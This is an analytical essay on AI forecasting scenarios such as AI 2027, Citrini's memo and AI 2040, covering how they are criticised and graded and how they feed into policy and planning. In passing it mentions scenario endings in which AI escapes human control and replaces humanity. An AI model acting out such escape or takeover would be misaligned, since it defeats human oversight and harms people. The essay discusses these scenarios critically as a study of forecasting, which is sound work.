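Another difficulty is that the memo's narrator already knows how events turned out. He says the most popular and convincing objection "at the time" was that technology creates more jobs than it destroys, which implies that events have since refuted it. The memo does give a reason to doubt the objection, which is that AI gets better at the same tasks displaced workers would turn to. That reason deserves an answer, but the past tense doesn't make it any stronger. A reader can test any report from the future by putting its sentences into the present tense and asking what evidence is left.

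*Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a reply to Citrini's memo by Frank Flight of the trading firm Citadel Securities. Flight mocked the idea of inferring the future of jobs "with significant certainty" from a hypothetical scenario, although Citrini hadn't claimed certainty. His better argument is against the memo's central claim that the spiral has "no natural brake". Replacing so many office workers would take vastly more computing power than AI uses now, and the demand would raise its price. Once AI cost more than a person for some task, companies would stop replacing people who do that task. If Flight is right, the spiral slows down whatever happens to DoorDash or Zendesk. Citrini could answer that the price of computing will fall faster than demand grows, and the two sides would then be arguing about the memo's central claim.

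### Choosing a form

Citrini's memo is one of several forms an author can choose, and each tends to mislead readers in its own way:

| Form | What it does well | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Dated future history, such as *AI 2027* | Readers can question every step and check the early ones | Readers take the dates as firm forecasts |
| Day in the life, such as the official's morning | Readers see what the change means for one person | It skips the years in which somebody might have prevented the outcome |
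| Report written from the future, such as Citrini's memo | The narrator can explain causes and bring in figures naturally | Hindsight makes events look inevitable, and invented data look real |
| Short story, such as the one about Sable | Readers care what happens and can follow the characters' motives | The plot needs obstacles and a climax, whether or not they are likely |
| Analytic report, such as GO-Science's | The author can state assumptions, probabilities and opposing views | Nobody may notice that the separate parts don't fit together |

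An author can combine forms. The second version of the ministry scene is a day in the life with a short history inside it and analytic notes around it. The AI Futures Project published research supplements alongside its story of dated events. Combining forms lets an author use each for what it does best, as long as the story doesn't sound more certain than the research.

### Marcus's criticism of AI 2027

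The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, thinks the project failed here. He calls *AI 2027* a work of fiction, written like a thriller but "crafted to look like science", with interactive graphs and many citations. He praises the supplement on AI that can program better than any human. But he says it shows only that such AI could arrive in 2027, and that just one of its forecasters was even 50 percent confident that it would. He complains that the story never conveys this uncertainty.

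Marcus also argues that the storytelling covers up missing steps. The story has a series of AI systems, each more capable than the last. In the story, one of them improves because data centres full of copies produce training data day and night. Marcus objects that this works for mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, but that nobody knows how to do it for questions such as the effect of a tariff on the world economy. For the next system, the story moves to the president, who has seen an early version in a briefing. Marcus thinks such political scenes distract readers from asking how anyone built the system.

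This is a serious criticism, because the central claim depends on AI continuing to improve. The supplements may contain good answers, but a reader of the story needs at least a summary of them where the doubt arises.

His calculation is much weaker. He supposes that the story needs eight independent things to happen, gives each a 5 percent chance, and multiplies them to get about 4 in 100 billion. He concludes that the chance of the story's ending, in which AI has replaced humans with tame, human-like creatures, is indistinguishable from zero. But the steps aren't independent, since an AI that greatly speeds up research makes several of the later steps more likely. The claim that AI might wipe people out also doesn't depend on the creatures, and a note saying so would have made the calculation irrelevant.

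Kokotajlo responded to similar criticisms in the interview without naming Marcus. He agreed that this exact scenario was extremely unlikely, but he still expected actual events to resemble it broadly. He answered the charge of science fiction by saying that the team had been trying to predict events.

Marcus also fears that such stories speed up the race they warn against, by helping AI companies raise money and alarming hawks in Washington and Beijing. Kokotajlo admitted that this worry keeps him up at night a bit, but he thinks companies would find another excuse if *AI 2027* didn't exist, and that the public needs to know where things are heading. He said he would feel silly telling people on a bus not to mention the cliff ahead in case the driver accelerated.

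### Vivid claims and checkable ones

*AI 2027* defends its level of detail in the introduction by saying that claims about the future are often "frustratingly vague", and argues that concrete predictions let people see years later who was right. This is a fair point, since someone who says that AI will transform office work in the coming years can never be proved wrong. In the scenario, the stock market rises 30 percent during 2026 and 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington. Anyone can check both at the end of the year.

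But this justifies only some of the details. Dates and numbers make a story checkable, though not necessarily vivid. The tame creatures do make it vivid, but nobody will be able to check that detail for years. A list of dated claims would have been enough if the only aim were to be checkable, and it would also have shown which claims bear on the conclusion. If the stock market does rise 30 percent, for example, that is hardly evidence that AI will escape human control.

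Vivid scenes need a different defence, which is that people read them. According to Marcus, even Vice President Vance claims to have read *AI 2027*, and Vance probably wouldn't have read a list of forecasts about computing power. Marcus mostly welcomes the aim of getting people to act, but he objects that the story persuades beyond its evidence. His objection is fair where a scene takes the place of an argument, as with the president's briefing. It is less fair where a scene illustrates an argument made elsewhere that readers can easily find.

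In the ministry story, the official reads twelve files so that readers can picture her morning, and no future event could show whether twelve was right. An author who also wants to make a checkable claim could add a separate prediction, for example that by the end of 2035 at least one rich country will let a single official approve more than 1,000 AI-written benefit decisions in a day. This prediction would make a poor opening for a story, but readers could check it in 2036.

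## Testing a scenario and using it to decide

Even a claim with a number and a date can be hard to grade. Suppose someone checks in 2036 whether any rich country let one official approve more than 1,000 AI-written benefit decisions in a day. They find a manager at a pensions office who signs an order every January raising a million payments in line with inflation, each calculated by a program. Whether this counts depends on what the author meant by an AI-written decision, and by 2036 the author will have a reason to prefer one answer.

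Forecasters can find it hard to judge whether their own predictions came true. In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster who had predicted that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year soon decided the prediction had failed, then found the question more ambiguous than expected. A two-year scorecard for Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI forecast, *Situational Awareness*, lists what would change each grade, which is a sensible precaution.

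### Scoring the claims that are due

Most of Kokotajlo's "What 2026 Looks Like", from August 2021, can now be checked. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander wrote that Kokotajlo "got it all right", then listed exceptions. In the story, the United States restricts chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI beats people at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. The expected rise in AI-made propaganda didn't happen.

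Alexander worked on *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo, so he isn't an independent judge. The score also lacks a comparison. If most people who followed AI closely in 2021 would have written much the same story, its success is only weak evidence that Kokotajlo's method works.

The grading of *AI 2027* is more systematic. In the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo gave each numerical claim a pace, where 1 means that events kept up with the story and 0.5 means that they went half as fast. For example, the story has AI companies worth $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI was worth that much in October, after six months, which by simple division is a pace of about a third. Some of the results were:

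| Claim | In the story | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Company valuation of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's lead over its American rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

Overall, they estimated that the quantities in the story had changed at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, while most of the claims without numbers were on schedule. They called one of these claims, about companies writing down rules for their models' behaviour, an easy prediction because it was already true when they published it.

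Readers can use the pace to shift the later dates. The story's takeoff fills 2027, which begins 21 months after publication. At 65 percent of the story's pace, 21 months become 32, so the takeoff would begin around the end of 2027 and finish in mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so their estimate for the takeoff moved to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Both estimates assume that events will follow the story's path, only later.

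By the summer of 2026 the score had improved. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), put the pace at 70 to 90 percent, which Kokotajlo summarized as 75 percent. But they had also dropped old claims from the list, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, so the SWE-bench miss no longer counted. Comparing the new score with the earlier one therefore doesn't show how much AI progress sped up.

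They judged the story's account of early 2026, when AI takes over much of the coding, very accurate. Its account of mid-2026, when the Chinese government brings the country's AI projects together, looked wrong. Their largest numerical error was in how much the public cares about AI. The survey they had chosen showed no increase, although they thought interest had plainly grown, and they wondered whether they should have picked another measure.

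Outside graders haven't been stricter. In *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), one reader concluded that every prediction for August 2025 had essentially come true by the end of September, a delay of about a month, although the scenario's own authors recorded the SWE-bench miss. The story was only five months old at the end of August, so a month's delay means events moved at about 83 percent of the predicted pace. The *AI 2027 Tracker* follows 53 predictions, and its author reports that the scenario's risks have tended to arrive before its capabilities. The author also wants the tracker to create a sense of urgency, so he or she isn't a neutral judge either.

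### What the score shows

Even honest authors have many choices to make when they grade themselves. Seven of the 15 numerical claims in the first grading were about computing power. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged by category so that these wouldn't dominate, and got 58 to 66 percent. Averaging the individual claims would have given 75 percent, and taking their median would have given 84 percent, so their choice made their own scenario look worse.

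One claim has two possible scores because the published graph contained an error. METR measures the length of tasks AI can complete by how long they would take a person. Progress on this measure was at 1.04 times the pace of the forecast the model should have produced, but 0.66 times the pace shown in the graph. Readers will prefer the first score if they want to know how well the model works, or the second if they relied on the graph.

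The score for uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up people's work, has a different problem, which is that the scenario's starting estimate was too high. A METR trial found that experienced programmers took 19 percent longer with AI tools, while believing that the tools had made them 20 percent faster. The trial appeared after *AI 2027*, whose authors then lowered their estimate of uplift in early 2025. One of them explained at Second Thoughts, a website that had checked the scenario, that this correction was the main reason uplift scored only 17 percent.

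Even if every claim for 2025 came true, that would be little evidence for the story's ending. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 25 percent chance that the whole story is broadly right. If it is, she gives the claims for 2025 an 80 percent chance of coming true. If it isn't, she still gives them 70 percent, because a sceptic could also have expected better coding agents and higher revenue. If the claims come true, Bayes' rule raises her 25 percent to only about 28 percent. The claims she doubts most, that AI will automate its own research and escape control, aren't due until 2027 or later. Lifland and Kokotajlo themselves expected that, even at the end of 2026, it would be hard to be confident about whether the takeoff would begin in 2027.

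People can also agree about test scores but disagree about what they mean. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* notes that someone may expect rapid progress on the tests and still expect human-level AI to take a long time, because they consider the tests a poor guide to it. If the scores then rise as expected, that isn't evidence against their longer timeline.

One bad guess can also outweigh several good ones. A reader commenting on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes Alexander's review of an older forecast by Ajeya Cotra. She came close on how much companies would spend and how much computing power they would get per dollar. But she expected algorithms to improve by about 30 percent a year, and they improved by about 200 percent, which ruined the forecast. An author could deal with this problem by marking, before any results come in, which two or three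 claims the scenario's ending depends on. Another reader complained that nobody can yet grade AI 2027's claims about whether AI systems have the goals their makers intended, since a system may seem fine until something goes wrong.

### Putting a policy into a story

A scenario can also be used to test a proposal. In October 2025, the AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* asked anyone with a plan for advanced AI to write a plausible story in which the plan makes things better. At each step the author asks what happens next, and whether anyone in the story could do better for themselves by acting differently. Many plans supposedly fall apart at this point, for one of these reasons:

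| Weakness | Example |
|---|---|
| Pleasant words without a plan | "Democratic, multinational development" of AI, with no account of who decides what |
| A bad analogy | Retraining office workers as in the past, although AI may soon do their new jobs too |
| No thought about consequences | Beating China to advanced AI, with no idea what to do with a year's lead |
| Optimistic assumptions | A treaty whose members never look for a way to break it |
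| Inconsistency | A treaty that depends on inspection technology nobody has built |
| Missing the main problem | A liability law for a company that fears losing control of its AI but also fears losing the race |

The treaty without inspections was the project's own mistake. In its next scenario, the United States and China were to pause AI development before AI could outperform the best programmers. While writing it, its authors noticed that most of the technology for checking compliance didn't exist yet. They added a crash programme to develop the missing technology and gave such a programme higher priority in their real recommendations.

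The same test works on the labour ministry. Suppose a proposal limits each official to 80 signed decisions a day, as the union might have demanded, and the finance ministry still won't pay for the extra staff. Claimants wait for months and complain. The minister could hire temporary staff who sign their 80 files a day without opening them, or rename most claims "automatic renewals" so that the limit doesn't apply. Because nobody in this story gains anything by reading a file, the author might change the proposal so that auditors hide some deliberately wrong decisions in each batch, and the ministry has to withdraw the batch if the official misses them.

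But the temporary staff and the renaming are guesses too. If the country's courts stop such tricks, the original limit might work well, and the author would have given up a good law because they imagined the minister wrongly. They could just as easily keep a bad law because they imagined a helpful minister.

The AI Futures Project replies that people can then argue about which story is more plausible, which is better than arguing about slogans. It also treats the test as a minimum standard, like the blueprint a builder must submit with a bid, so passing doesn't make a plan good. This is reasonable, but passing the test requires only one plausible story in which a plan helps, so a single story in which it fails settles little. A liability law, for example, may do nothing in a race between two companies but help a great deal against criminals who misuse AI, so whether it is worth having depends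 on how likely each future is. An official can learn more by testing the law in several scenarios, which is how GO-Science and the Centre for Future Generations intended their sets of scenarios to be used.

A reader of the AI Futures Project's essay also objected that presidents often act on vanity or whim rather than in their country's interests. One of the authors replied that a plan may rely on a leader behaving irrationally if it includes an argument that he will do so in the way the plan requires. Another reader pointed out that every story rests on unstated assumptions about who is allowed to decide and who will obey. In the ministry example, the author assumes that auditors can order a minister to withdraw a batch.

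### AI 2040

The promised scenario has appeared, and Axios' *First look* (2026) reported on it on 9 July. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the story, the United States and China make a deal with inspections and delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Life still changes enormously, with only 8 percent of Americans in paid work by the mid-2030s, according to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

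Kokotajlo told Lawfare in August that the scenario is deliberately optimistic about governments and "just sort of assumes" that they do what it recommends. It can therefore show what would follow if governments adopted the plan, but it is weak evidence that they would. Getting them to adopt it may be the hardest part, and the authors' own test of whether everyone is following their incentives applies there.

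He also had a possible regret about the order of events. In the story, apart from some minor laws, nothing important happens until the deal with China. He now thinks serious American regulation would more realistically come first and would make the deal easier to reach. An American official who took the published order literally might wait for China before doing anything at home.

Readers doubted other steps. One asked why the American government never takes over the AI companies, since by 2028 voters in the story are worried and candidates compete to propose dramatic measures. Another argued, in the comments at the AI Futures Project, that China was much more than 10 percent likely to sign the deal and keep a secret project, because the deal would slow the Americans anyway. The scenario at least gave these readers particular steps to dispute. Politicians may not read that far, and a commenter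 on *AI 2040* at the Effective Altruism Forum suspected that much of it is too strange to persuade them.

### Indicators and triggers

A scenario can also help people prepare. Sarma and colleagues, whose RAND report compares this to defence planning, advise planners to choose scenarios that are plausible, consequential and demanding, especially ones for which nobody has prepared well. They add that preparing for a hard case often produces tools that help in easier ones. They also give the opposing argument that a planner can justify almost any expense by pointing to a terrible enough future, and that the money could have gone to present problems.

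A planner who has chosen some scenarios can use indicators and triggers to notice which one is coming closer. An indicator is something she keeps measuring, such as the share of AI research that AI does. A trigger is a value of the indicator at which she has agreed to review her plans. Sarma and colleagues give two examples. Anyone relying on slow progress should reconsider if AI can complete multi-week software projects without help, or if it automates more than half of AI research.

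They warn against turning triggers into "trip wires" that set off a fixed response. AI has already passed professional exams and many tests that were expected to stay hard for years, and policy hardly changed at any of these points. Thresholds are hard to choose in advance, and when one is reached, people argue about what it means. A trigger that requires officials to hold a meeting is easier to defend than one that requires them to pass a law.

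The best kind of indicator depends on the decision. Sarma and colleagues think security measures should respond to what AI can do in tests, since a system that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a problem before anyone sells it. Help for displaced workers can wait for signs in employment and wages, but the government needs years beforehand to build the offices and set aside the money. For the labour ministry, a useful indicator might be the average time an official spends on each decision, with a review if it falls below two minutes.

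Measurement is often the weak point. For example, estimates of coding uplift, meaning how many times faster AI makes coding, vary widely. Anthropic staff surveyed in April 2026 put it at 4 on average. A METR study found only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Kokotajlo and his colleagues use a simple formula in which uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo guesses that uplift is now 2, that the doubling takes 5 months, and that a company could do without human programmers at an uplift of 20. On those guesses, uplift minus 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. It would take 33 months starting from an uplift of 1.2, and 13 months starting from 4. If a government had set a trigger at an uplift of 3, the survey would show it had already been reached, while the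 study would not.

The companies doing AI research hold the most informative data on how much AI speeds it up, so outsiders mostly depend on what those companies report. Indicators also go out of date fast. Sarma and colleagues report in one chapter that a Google system had scored about 85 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning about unfamiliar puzzles, but the table of indicators in their next chapter still lists the leading systems as far below expert level on it.

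The RAND report recommends keeping forecasting institutions independent of the organisations whose future they predict. The language models GPT 5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus drafted most of the report, including this advice, and they came from three of those organisations. This gives readers a reason to look closely at what the human reviewers checked, though it doesn't make the advice wrong.

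### Forecasts that change what they predict

Unlike a weather forecast, a forecast of AI may affect what it predicts. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's Law, which began as an observation about how fast chips were improving. The industry then used it as a schedule, and Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because any company that didn't keep pace expected to fall behind. A forecast of rapid AI progress could similarly speed up that progress by attracting money and talent. It could also lead governments to slow AI down.

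A scenario is hard to score when publishing it can change what happens. If *AI 2027* frightened a government into imposing strict controls and nothing in its second half happened, it would score very badly even though it had worked as a warning. If it persuaded investors to build more data centres, its score would improve for a reason unrelated to its authors' foresight.

The authors have dealt with part of the problem by changing what they forecast. Since the summer of 2026, they have given dates for a world in which AI develops as fast as is technically possible, without a government slowing it. This separates a technical judgement from a political one and lets them recommend a delay without contradicting their forecast. But if a government does slow AI down, nobody will be able to check the dates directly.

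### Whether scenarios improve decisions

There is little evidence that scenario planning leads to better decisions. It is supposed to correct tunnel vision, in which people consider only familiar futures, and anchoring, in which they stay too close to the first assumption they hear. Abdelwahed and colleagues describe the evidence for this as mixed. The probabilities that Tetlock's experts gave to several detailed futures added up to more than 100 percent, which suggests that scenarios can even introduce errors. The AI Futures Project also warns that authors may overestimate the chance of a future just because they have written it out.

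Comparing organisations that use scenarios with those that don't wouldn't show whether scenarios improve decisions. According to Abdelwahed and colleagues, structured scenario planning is mostly limited to organisations that can afford a dedicated team, and these probably have other advantages. Shell's preparation for the oil embargo is a famous success, but people remember it because the embargo happened. GO-Science reported that officials had used its first set of AI scenarios widely, which shows demand for them but not whether they improved anyone's decisions.

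Checking whether a set of scenarios included the event that later happened isn't enough either. When Abdelwahed and colleagues tried their program on shipping through the Suez Canal, starting from January 2021, the stories included the blockage of March 2021 and the diversion of ships from the Red Sea in December 2023, but left out the production stops of January 2024. The trial was about a manufacturer's stock of parts, so the manufacturer most needed to know about the stops.

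A better test would give similar groups of officials the same problem, let only some groups work with scenarios, and have judges compare the plans without knowing which groups used them. This would still measure only the judges' opinion of the plans, and nobody can yet compare plans for human-level AI with what happened. An organisation can run a smaller version by asking each official to write down a decision before reading the scenarios and again afterward. If nobody's decision changes, the exercise probably had no effect on it. If many officials change theirs, the organisation still has to find out whether they learned about a danger they had overlooked or were only impressed by a good story.
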